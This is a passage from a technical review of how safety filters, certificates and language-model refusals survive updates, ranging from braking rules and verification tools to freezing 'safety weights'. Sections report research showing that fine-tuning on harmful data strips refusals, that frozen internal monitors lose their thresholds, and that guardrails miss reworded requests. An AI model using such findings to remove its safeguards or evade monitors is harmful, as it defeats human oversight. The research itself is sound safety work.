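Lv and colleagues draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the original policy and certificate unchanged outside it. For example, if the obstacle occupies positions 2 to 3 m along a line, a margin of 1 m gives a box from 1 to 4 m. Inside the box, the software first tries to repair the certificate without changing the policy. If that fails, it adjusts both together, and as a last resort it retrains them for that region. It then checks that the machine stays safe when entering or leaving the box.

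The method succeeded with all five new obstacles across four test systems and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining everything from scratch failed in most cases, and where it worked, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals. Tens of seconds may be acceptable for a mining robot that can wait while the software adjusts to a fallen rock, but a moving vehicle would need other protection in the meantime.

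The repair deals with new unsafe regions but assumes the machine still responds as before, so it would not correct for worn brakes. The certificate also applies to only one policy, because the next state x′ depends on that policy's action. Further fine-tuning could therefore invalidate it as easily as a new obstacle could. Xiong and Jagannathan's proof avoids this problem because it covers any action the network proposes.

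A filter that uses camera images may have no single number or region to correct. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, built filters that use images, laser scans or both to adjust a humanoid robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds. Li trained them in a detailed visual reconstruction of an environment, with a blue bin as the obstacle and a safety boundary 1 m around it.

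For the real robot, Li fine-tuned the filters on recordings of physical demonstrations and tested them before and after, using a bin about 25 cm in radius. The filters that combined images and laser scans had the fewest collisions and kept the robot furthest from obstacles. Fine-tuning adapted the filters to the real sensors' output, but it also changed the weights that Li had tested in simulation, so the simulation results are for different filters from the ones that finally ran on the robot.

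### Locking or updating?

If the component is locked, engineers can state exactly which conditions their evidence covers, such as speeds up to 20 m/s and brakes that deliver at least 8 m/s². They can then check those conditions with ordinary maintenance.

Automatic updating makes the updating software, and every sensor it relies on, part of the safety system. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that the brakes deliver 10 m/s² when they deliver only 8. The software would shorten the braking distance to 20 m, and the vehicle would hit an obstacle at about 9 m/s, whereas the locked rule would have stopped it in time.

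The case for updating is strongest when conditions vary too widely for one setting. On ice, a vehicle might slow at only 1 m/s², so it would need 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. A locked rule that was safe on ice would make the vehicle almost useless on a dry road.

Engineers can often get much of the benefit without retraining. They could freeze the formula v²/2a but let the measured value of a vary within a range they have tested, such as 5 to 8 m/s². Alternatively, they could keep the 25 m rule and limit the vehicle's speed. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the rule would still be safe at speeds up to √(2·6·25) ≈ 17 m/s.

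Another precaution is to let automatic updates make the filter stricter but require an engineer's approval to relax it. HJ-Patch partly works this way, because it can only remove states from the safe set it starts with. This approach would have limited the damage from the faulty brake sensor. A stricter filter is not always safer, though, as Tabbara and colleagues found with their most cautious one.

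These compromises suit filters with a few measurable settings. They are much harder to apply to a camera-based filter like Li's, where thousands of weights may change at once and none has a physical meaning that an engineer could use to set limits. For such a filter, locking the weights and restricting where the machine operates seems safer than continuous retraining, at least until engineers have tested the retrained version.

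### NIST's argument for continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, argued more generally against fixed protection. It announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and called for AI security to move away from a "one and done" model. Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. If the proof applied to every safety component, it would be a strong argument against freezing one.

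Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails that block forbidden prompts to a language model. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It has three steps:

1. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for some forbidden prompt x.
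2. Write a program that searches for a proof of this statement for any forbidden prompt and outputs the first prompt for which it finds one. The program hardly grows as n increases, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n.
3. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the statement is true for some prompts but has no proof that a checker could verify.

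Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but this does not clearly follow from the proof. The unprovable statement in the proof is about program length, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program length.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for models that can produce text of any length, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. Some rules can still be enforced perfectly.

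A computer can easily check whether the vehicle satisfies its braking rule by comparing the gap with v²/2a. Xiong and Jagannathan's filter likewise checks whether their proof covers every possible next state. Vassilev's paper analyses attacks through text prompts, not physical controllers, so it gives no reason to think a frozen braking filter must eventually fail.

The argument is more relevant to robots that follow written instructions. A guardrail that has to recognise every harmful request must handle ambiguous language and attackers who can keep rewording the request. A separate filter that limits the robot's speed near people does not have to interpret the instruction.

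NIST's advice to keep looking for weaknesses is still useful for physical controllers, because the task policy, the machine and its surroundings change even when nobody is attacking them. For example, engineers need to test the vehicle's brakes regularly and lower its speed limit as soon as the brakes deliver less than 8 m/s² of deceleration.

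## Can the safety-relevant weights inside one network be found and locked?

A separate filter can keep a robot from hitting a person because a sensor can measure the distance between them. Other dangers depend on what the objects are. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing something to a baby. The movement is the same for a toy and a knife, so the robot has to understand the scene and the instruction. The network that does this often also moves the arm. To lock the safe behaviour, engineers would have to find the weights responsible for it inside a network that must keep learning its job.

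Researchers have found weights that influence safety, but freezing them has given only limited protection. Almost all the evidence comes from language models that developers trained to refuse harmful requests. This evidence is relevant to robots because, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains, developers build vision-language-action models by fine-tuning pre-trained vision-language networks on robot demonstrations. Layers depend on one another in the same way in both kinds of model, but the location of the important weights and the measured failure rates may differ because a robot refuses by not moving rather than by producing text.

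### A frozen alarm that stops firing

Suppose one unit inside a vehicle's network acts as an alarm. It receives two numbers, called features, from earlier layers, multiplies them by its weights, 2 and −1, and adds the results. If the sum is above zero, the alarm fires and later layers apply the brakes. When a pedestrian steps out, the features are (0.6, 0.9), so the sum is 2·0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3 and the alarm fires.

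Engineers now freeze the alarm's weights and fine-tune the earlier layers to read road signs better. For the same pedestrian, those layers then produce the features (0.5, 1.1). The sum is 2·0.5 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the alarm stays silent even though its weights are still (2, −1).

Freezing the earlier layers too would keep the features at (0.6, 0.9), but fine-tuning could still change how the later layers use the alarm's output. If they originally multiplied that output by 10 to set the braking, and fine-tuning reduced the factor to 1, the braking command would fall from 3 m/s² to 0.3 m/s². To lock the behaviour completely, engineers would have to freeze every weight between the camera and the brakes that can affect it. A single network also uses most of those weights for its task.

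An adapter can silence the alarm without changing any original weight. Let W₀ = (2, −1), and suppose training produces an adapter BA = (0, −0.5). With the original features x = (0.6, 0.9), the output is

W₀x + BAx = 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15.

W₀ is identical to the validated version, but the alarm no longer fires. SLowRL's robot also learned through adapters, so it needed a separate filter.

### How researchers locate safety weights

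One approach scores every weight separately. If L measures how badly a model does at refusing harmful requests, the score of a weight w is |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a slope ∂L/∂w of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a slope of 0.3 scores 0.03, so the smaller weight matters more.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, calculated these scores once for refusals and once for ordinary instructions, then selected weights that scored high for safety but not for usefulness. These made up about 3% of all weights in two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The second set of scores was necessary because many of the top safety weights also supported general language ability, which a model needs to understand a request and recognise it as harmful.

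Another approach looks for whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's internal state for pairs of questions. In the early layers, a harmless and a harmful question look about as similar as two harmless ones. In the middle layers, a gap opens between the two kinds of pair. To find the edges of this region, the researchers strengthened or weakened groups of layers and counted how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The region they settled on differs between models:

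| Model | Total layers | Safety layers | Share of layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3 mini | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains the others. They report that it preserves safety much better than full fine-tuning, with similar task performance and less computation. In seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Baek adds that the gap did not appear in versions of the models without safety training, which suggests that safety training creates it. Baek also notes that the researchers tested few models and relied on a small private set of about 700 questions.

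Other groups have placed the important layers elsewhere. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals in Llama 3 were most sensitive to the 13th layer, just past the end of SPPFT's range, but it tested only from the 11th layer onwards. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) put the changes most critical to safety in layers 25 to 30 of a 30-layer model. These methods measure different things, so their results could all be correct and still leave engineers without a clear answer about what to freeze.

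### Do the methods find the same weights twice?

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, propose three requirements for a real "safety region". Changing it should change safety, changing it should not affect other abilities, and different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same region. They tested the third requirement on four methods for finding such regions.

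They could not reproduce the layer ranges in any of the four models in the table. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the gap in the middle layers of every safety-trained model it examined, so the gap may be real even if its exact edges are hard to establish.

For the other three methods, Li and colleagues located the region ten times, using a different set of questions each time. They divided the number of weights that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. The ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but in one case it was 0.01. When they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, the ratio fell to 0.37 or less.

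This measure is strict. Suppose each of the ten regions contains 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten and 20 are unique to that region. The score is then 80 / (80 + 10·20) = 0.29. The regions could therefore have a fairly stable core even when the score is near the bottom of the usual range. But the scores show that engineers who use only one set of questions will probably freeze some weights that matter little and miss others that matter.

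### What freezing protects against

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights they identified does not generally stop later fine-tuning from making the model unsafe, perhaps because training creates new routes around the frozen weights.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, reached a similar conclusion for layers. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples while keeping SPPFT's published layers frozen. The share of harmful requests the models refused fell from over 92% to at most 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

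In six other models, the group froze every layer from the input up to the point where putting back the original internal state was enough to restore refusal. The frozen layers produced the same output as before for the same input, yet refusals stayed near zero because training had changed how the later layers responded to that output.

In all six models, freezing did reduce the share of answers that Llama Guard, a text-safety classifier, rated unsafe. Freezing layers elsewhere produced almost none of this improvement. In the model that improved most, the unsafe share fell from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Many of the answers that Llama Guard rated safe contained legal or ethical warnings but no explicit refusal.

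Freezing layers also helped when few of the training examples were harmful. When 5% of the training data was harmful, a Llama model with frozen layers still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may therefore help an operator whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses the data to make the model unsafe.

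Lee and colleagues also tested something close to the frozen alarm. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the original model's internal state, froze it and applied it to the fine-tuned models. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it still scored the harmful one higher in 75% to 99.5% of pairs. But its fixed threshold no longer worked well, and in 49 of 72 tests it classified at most 60% of requests correctly.

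Both results are possible because fine-tuning can shift all the scores together. Suppose two harmful requests originally score 0.3 and 0.5, two harmless ones score −0.2 and −0.4, and the alarm fires above zero. If every score falls by 0.6, the harmful requests still rank highest, at −0.3 and −0.1, but the alarm never fires. Adjusting the threshold with harmless requests gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so it was not a reliable fix. Engineers who freeze a monitor that reads another network's internal state would need to test its threshold after every update to that network.

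*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly notes that a model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing them. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models that had never received safety training made this distinction almost as well as safety-trained ones. The knowledge that survives fine-tuning seems to be general knowledge about the requests, which is of little use if the model no longer acts on it.

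### Freezing combinations of weights

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues that freezing individual weights fails because safety depends on combinations of them. For example, suppose the alarm has weights (2, −1) and dangerous scenes always produce the features (0.6, 0.8), so its response is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If engineers freeze the 2 but training changes the −1 to −1.6, the response falls to 1.2 − 1.28 = −0.08 and the alarm stays silent.

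Engineers can describe the same two weights by their responses in two perpendicular directions. The response to (0.6, 0.8) is 0.4, and the response to (0.8, −0.6) is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. If engineers freeze the 0.4 and let training change only the 2.2, both original weights can change, but the alarm always gives 0.4 for the dangerous scene.

Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, does this for large layers in four steps:

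1. It records the inputs that reach a layer while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and collects them in a matrix H.
2. It calculates HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they appear in those inputs.
3. It rewrites the layer's weights W as W̃ = WU, so that each new number describes a response along one of these directions.
4. It freezes the numbers that most affect refusals, usually 10% of them, and trains the rest.

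The group measured how often a model failed to refuse harmful requests, including ones reworded to get past its safeguards. In a first experiment, a safety-trained Llama 2 model learned a new task with different parts frozen:

| Frozen part | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---:|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% of original weights | 34.0% |
| 30% of original weights | 21.4% |
| 50% of original weights | 18.4% |
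| 10% after the change of coordinates | 14.7% |

The change of coordinates looks less important in another of their experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, a Llama 2 chat model failed to refuse 20.8% of harmful requests. Freezing the most safety-relevant original weights reduced this to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune reduced it to 6.9%, so most of the improvement did not require the new coordinates. The new coordinates also lowered maths accuracy from 40.4% to 39.0%. Freezing 1% of the numbers in the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%.

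The choice of which weights to freeze can greatly affect safety. SN-Tune, an earlier method that freezes "safety neurons", did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all six models in the main comparisons. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 9.3% to 54.4%. It is unclear why freezing would make safety worse. Kim and colleagues used a different learning rate for each method, which may explain part of the gap.

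Their new tasks were ordinary, such as maths and medical questions, so the results don't contradict Lee and colleagues' failures on harmful data. The method also has the alarm's original weakness. If training changes the earlier layers so that a dangerous scene no longer produces features in the expected direction, the frozen weights no longer determine the response.

### Limiting the update instead

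Freezing either fixes a weight or leaves it free to change. Das and colleagues instead penalise changes according to how sensitive each direction is. In their two-dimensional example, the penalty is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂², where Δ₁ is a change in a sensitive direction and Δ₂ a change in a less sensitive one. A change of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09 in the sensitive direction and 0.01 in the less sensitive one, so training can still move the weights in the sensitive direction if the benefit is large enough.

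They report up to 50% less loss of safe behaviour than with ordinary adapters, at similar task performance. However, their formula measures sensitivity using the error on the new task. The evidence linking sensitivity to safety comes from a separate experiment, in which changes in the most sensitive directions damaged refusals. Elastic weight consolidation, which only partly prevented forgetting in Frozen Lake, uses a related penalty.

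Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain the model's output instead of locking its weights. They compared a safety-trained model with the same model before safety training and listed the 50 words or word fragments whose probability had increased most in answers to harmful questions, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the probability of these words in the model without safety training cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised the probability of 50 random words instead, the rate was 35%.

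During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. It penalises differences between the two models' probabilities for the safety words, using the formula

Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p is the frozen copy's probability for word v and q is the new model's. For example, if the copy gives "cannot" 80% and "can" 20%, while the new model gives each 50%, the penalty is about 0.19. It is zero when the two agree. Since a harmful training example can also make the frozen copy less likely to refuse, PACT mixes in a second prediction that the copy makes without seeing the request.

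Wang and colleagues ran tests using training data with up to 10% harmful examples. Depending on the model and data, 6% to 9% of harmful requests succeeded on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. This approach would be hard to copy in a robot, because a sequence of joint movements has no equivalent of the phrase "I cannot".

Engineers can also change the training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* uses the model's most safety-sensitive layer to find examples that look harmless but that the model represents similarly to unsafe answers. Removing them before training Llama 3 to write code reduced harmful answers from 28% to 22%, without lowering its coding score. For maths training, the reduction was less than one percentage point. *SaLoRA* (2025) instead adds a fixed safety module to the adapter, and *Trained on Harm, Still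 Refusing* rewards the model for continuing to refuse during fine-tuning.

### When a safety score measures ability

Comparing these methods is difficult because fine-tuning also changes what a model is able to do. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four language models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. One of Alibaba's Qwen models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and it often did the same when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard rated many of these single-letter answers as unsafe, although they gave no dangerous help, and the model's measured harmfulness rose from 27% to as much as 49%.

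A method that makes a model's answers coherent again can then appear to restore safety. SafeLoRA, for example, limits an adapter's changes to directions associated with safety training. With it, the Qwen model's measured harmfulness fell to about 4%, but the model's answers also became more coherent, so the drop overstates how much safety improved.

The opposite mistake is to credit a method with safety while ignoring the loss of ability. On science questions, SafeLoRA lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 74.1% to 67.7% but its harmful answers only from 3.6% to 3.3%. On maths problems, another setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Safety results also depend on the test used. After maths training, the same Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend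 reporting how coherent the answers are alongside any safety score, and choosing training settings by how well the model does its new task.

In robots, lost ability tends to make a controller look safer. A robot that can't grip a knife can't hand one to a baby, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only completed accidents. To separate inability from caution, Chen and colleagues built pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They also recorded whether the robot started the task and whether it reached a nearly irreversible point, so a robot that carried the power bank to the stove and dropped it there would not count as safe.

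Four vision-language-action models, fine-tuned only on safe demonstrations, completed more unsafe tasks as they got better at the safe ones. In a pouring task with a flammable substance, π₀'s hazardous success rate rose from 1% early in training to 31% at the end. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. This does not show that training erased a safety behaviour, because the models may never have had one. The early versions may have lacked the skill to do harm. Freezing the weights of such an early model would preserve its lack of skill along with any safety behaviour it had.

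Chen and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which involved locating safety weights. They first added demonstrations in which the robot approached the objects and then returned to a safe position. The models learned to refuse based on superficial cues, which failed when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike.

The group also froze the whole robot policy and added a separate vision-language model as a judge, which could replace a dangerous action with a command to hold still. Fine-tuning the policy could not change the judge's weights, but the judge missed hazards it did not recognise and updated its decision only about every 20 steps. That may be often enough for a robot arm moving a power bank, but at ten steps a second, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s would cover 40 m between decisions.

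## What has to be verified again after an update?

After an update, engineers have to recheck every safety claim that depends on something the update changed. A separate, frozen safety filter leaves fewer claims to recheck, but claims about the whole machine need new evidence every time. If the update changes a network covered by a safety claim, engineers can sometimes reuse much of the earlier proof, though so far only for very small networks.

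### Tracing a change to the safety claims

Change-impact analysis identifies which claims an update affects. For each claim, engineers check whether it refers to the changed part, that part's outputs, or the states that the part steers the machine into.

Take the vehicle with a frozen filter that brakes 25 m before an obstacle. The table shows when four of its safety claims would need new evidence:

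| Claim | New task policy | New perception software | New brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the true gap and speed, the filter brakes in time | No | No | Yes |
| The measured gap is within 0.5 m of the true gap | If driving conditions change | Yes | No |
| The filter responds within a tenth of a second | If they share a processor | Yes | No |
| Fewer than one journey in a million ends in a collision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

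The first claim covers anything the task policy might propose, so a new policy can't affect it. The second may no longer hold if a new policy starts taking unlit roads, because nobody tested the sensors in those conditions. The third can fail if a larger task network slows down a shared processor.

Every update requires new evidence about the collision rate, because the task policy determines how often the filter has to act. Engineers can start by comparing how often the filter intervenes before and after the update.

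Two parts that work separately can also fail when combined. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that always brings a robot to its goal when used alone. With a filter that keeps the robot away from obstacles, the robot may stop permanently at an obstacle's edge, because the filter cancels the controller's push towards the goal. This depends partly on the controller, so a new task policy can cause it even if the filter is unchanged. The stationary robot satisfies the filter's definition of safety, but a car that stopped like this on a motorway would be in danger.

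### Reusing the bounds from an earlier proof

If a safety claim is about the updated network itself, for example because engineers have retrained the filter, they need a new proof that every input in a given range leads to a safe output. Many verification programs work through the network layer by layer and calculate bounds on each unit's value.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse each layer's input and output ranges from the original proof. If each updated layer still maps its old input range into its old output range, the proof also holds for the new network. A computer can check all the layers at the same time, because no check depends on another.

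A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)

n₂ = max(0, x₂ − 2x₁)

y = 2n₁ + 2n₂.

Both n₁ and n₂ can reach 3, so the verifier records that y is at most 12. Suppose the rest of the proof works for any y up to 12, and fine-tuning then changes both 2s in the last line to 2.1. If the verifier checks only that layer, it gets a bound of 2.1·3 + 2.1·3 = 12.6, which is too high. But n₁ reaches 3 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, and n₂ only when the signs are reversed, so they can't both be 3 at once. Checking the two layers together gives a true maximum of 6.3, so the old proof still holds.

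Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car whose network used camera images to choose a point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times, and checking the new versions took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original proof time, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks.

The image-processing layers stayed frozen during fine-tuning, and the verification covered only the layers after them. The proof therefore starts from the features that the frozen layers produce, within a range recorded on the track. It does not show that a picture of a bend produces the right features.

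The same paper covers an unchanged network that receives inputs outside the verified range. One method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is 100 and the new inputs are at most 0.02 outside the old range, the output can go at most 2 beyond its old range. An output that used to lie between 1 and 8 now lies between −1 and 10, which is acceptable if the safe range is −10 to 10.

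When these checks fail, the network may still be safe, because the calculated ranges may be too wide. In the worst case, engineers have to verify the whole network again.

### Reusing the cases from an earlier proof

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, a tool for verifiers that always reach a definite answer given enough time. When its bounds are too loose to give an answer, such a verifier picks a unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is negative and one where it isn't. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real failure. The splits form a tree of cases, and most of the work goes into finding good ones.

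IVAN starts the new proof from the old tree. It first removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds, and favours the kinds of split that worked well before. In the paper's small example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations. Starting from the final cases of the old tree needs five, and removing a poor split first reduces this to three.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut the time for a proof from 76 seconds to less than 2. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 units.

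However, these tests did not include fine-tuning. Most of the updates rounded the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which makes a network run faster, and others changed every weight at random. With random changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than starting again on all five image networks, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of them. An old proof seems to help only while the new network still resembles the old one, and months of task training could change a network much more than rounding does.

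### Training a network to keep its proofs

Engineers can also use the old proof during training, so that the update is less likely to break it. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to the network for each property that a verifier has proved. The certificate lists the permitted range of every unit. Retraining then has four steps:

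1. The software samples a few inputs covered by each certificate, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, a penalty discourages units from leaving their certified ranges.
3. The software checks each certificate layer by layer. If one no longer holds, it tries to prove the property again from scratch.
4. If that fails, it repairs the network by adjusting the constants that units add to their weighted sums.

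Suppose a certificate requires a unit's value to stay between 0 and 10, and after retraining the unit's weighted sum ranges from 3 to 9. Adding any constant between −3 and 1 keeps the value within bounds, and the software picks the middle one, −1. If the sum ranged from 3 to 15, no constant would work, and the software would look for a wider range that still proves the property.

Pham and Sun counted how many proved properties survived one round of retraining:

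| Network's task | Properties proved | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept with step 1 only | Kept with all steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 |
| Recognising digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Recognising photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Predicting income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The sampled inputs were enough for all but one network, which needed a repair that lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

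A certificate protects only the property it states. In another test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1. All 25 certificates, which concerned images of 0 and 1, still held after four rounds of retraining, but by then the network recognised only 34% of digits overall and none of the digits from 2 to 7. Keeping a fifth of the old training data raised the overall figure to 89.5%. Every certificate held in both cases, so an operator who looked only at the certificates would not have noticed the difference.

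### Proving the physics once

A range of permitted outputs is useful only if those outputs keep the moving machine safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove this separately, so engineers do not have to repeat the proof after retraining. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about machines that move continuously but receive commands at intervals.

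Their main example is a car approaching another car that drives at a constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between commands. The first stage proves that the car never hits the one in front if its controller follows certain rules. Full braking is always allowed. Holding the current speed is allowed only if

2B(p − vT) > v²,

which means that the car could still stop closing the gap in time after another interval T. A similar rule covers other accelerations. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with B = 8 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the formula requires a gap of more than 27 m, which matches the practical braking rule for the same vehicle.

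In the second stage, a verifier checks whether the network follows these rules in every state from which the car can still avoid a collision. If it does, the car is safe on a trip of any length. After retraining, engineers repeat only this stage, which took between 47 and 300 seconds for networks with 128 or 256 units.

The check found that the larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs, and some of those actions led to simulated crashes. The group retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. The verifier then proved the new version safe except at very small gaps, where a simple emergency brake could take over.

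The first proof treats B and T as symbols. If the brakes wear, engineers could therefore enter a lower value of B and repeat only the network check, but they would first have to detect the wear.

Teuber and colleagues also show why good test results are not enough. They trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail. They then checked eight published networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight, and found two safe and six unsafe. In one case, a network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. These checks took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours.

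Each of those networks had 270 units, the largest size the group had verified. IVAN handled thousands of units partly because most of the properties it checked were much narrower, such as whether small changes to one image could alter its label. Vision-language-action models have billions of parameters, and none of these methods can verify a network close to that size. For robots that use such models, proving a small separate filter safe is more realistic. Xiong and Jagannathan's filter, for example, needs no new proof when the task network changes.

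### Accepting only safe updates

Engineers can limit each training step to changes that keep the controller safe, rather than training a new version and then checking it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao and Borrelli (2025) add the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed backup controller. The network's output is zero at first, so the machine initially behaves exactly like the backup. At each training step, the software calculates a change to the network's weights, then replaces it with the nearest change that it estimates to be safe.

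Let g(θ) be a safety measurement for weights θ, where zero or less is safe. With a single weight, a change of Δ satisfies

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + sΔ + (L/2)Δ².

Here s is the slope of g, and L limits how quickly that slope can change. Suppose g is −0.5, s is 2 and L is 4. The new version is certain to be safe if the change Δ satisfies 2Δ + 2Δ² ≤ 0.5, which allows a change of up to about 0.21. If training proposes a change of 0.4, the software reduces it to that limit. Since every accepted version is safe, the next step starts from a safe version.

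In practice, neither s nor L is known, so the software estimates the effect of a change from the measured effects of recent ones. It starts with an optimistic value of L and raises it when measurements show that it was too low. The proof assumes that L is correct and that g covers every relevant state, but in the control experiment the software checked only a grid of 2,500 states.

In that experiment, a network controlling a simulated object on a line learned to imitate an aggressive controller that sometimes failed. The learned controller came to behave more like the aggressive one, and in sampled tests it still reached the target from everywhere the backup could. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the method is conservative. It can shorten or redirect a harmful change, but it doesn't search for a new way to improve.

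Chen, Mestres and colleagues use a related method, robust safe gradient flow, to deal with robots that get stuck at obstacles. Their filter keeps the robot out of the obstacles, and the training method ensures that every version of the main controller would reach the goal if there were no obstacles. They write this requirement as several conditions of the form C(θ) ≤ 0. Each update from θ to θ′ must satisfy

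C(θ′) ≤ (1 − γδ)·C(θ),

where γ and δ are settings whose product is less than 1. If γδ is 0.1, an update can use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the margin never reaches zero.

In one simulation with five obstacles, the original controller could trap the robot in three places. After training, the robot reached its goal from every starting point tested. The method covers only linear controllers and linear models of motion, not neural networks. Training also adjusted two of the filter's settings, so engineers who wanted a fully frozen filter would have to exclude them from training.

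### Small changes that add up

Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a large total change. Suppose an operator accepts an update if it alters at most 0.1% of safety decisions, such as whether to brake in a recorded situation. After 50 updates, up to 50 × 0.1% = 5% of decisions could differ from those of the validated version, although every update passed. The total may be lower because a later update can reverse an earlier one or alter the same decisions again.

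Small changes to a braking distance can also add up. If one network both drives and brakes, and each update may move its braking point by 10 cm, 50 updates can move it from 25 m to 20 m.

Engineers can prevent this by keeping the validated version and comparing every update with it, so that the limit applies to the total change. A fixed requirement, such as stopping before the obstacle, has the same advantage, because every version has to meet the same standard. Its safety margin can still shrink. If each update may use up a tenth of the remaining margin, 50 updates could leave only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the original. Every version would pass the check, but a slightly worn part might be enough to make the system violate the requirement.

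An overall score can also hide new mistakes in cases that the old version got right. Suppose a filter judges 990 of 1,000 dangerous situations correctly, and an updated version judges 995 correctly. The update may have corrected all ten old mistakes and introduced five new ones, possibly in situations that operators have come to trust the machine to handle.

Pham and Sun retrained a photograph classifier with some of its old data but without certificates. The last update lowered accuracy only from 46.1% to 45.8%, but the number of proved properties that still held fell from 17 to 8. Engineers therefore need to compare results case by case and keep every past failure in the test set after fixing it.

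### Reusing past operating evidence

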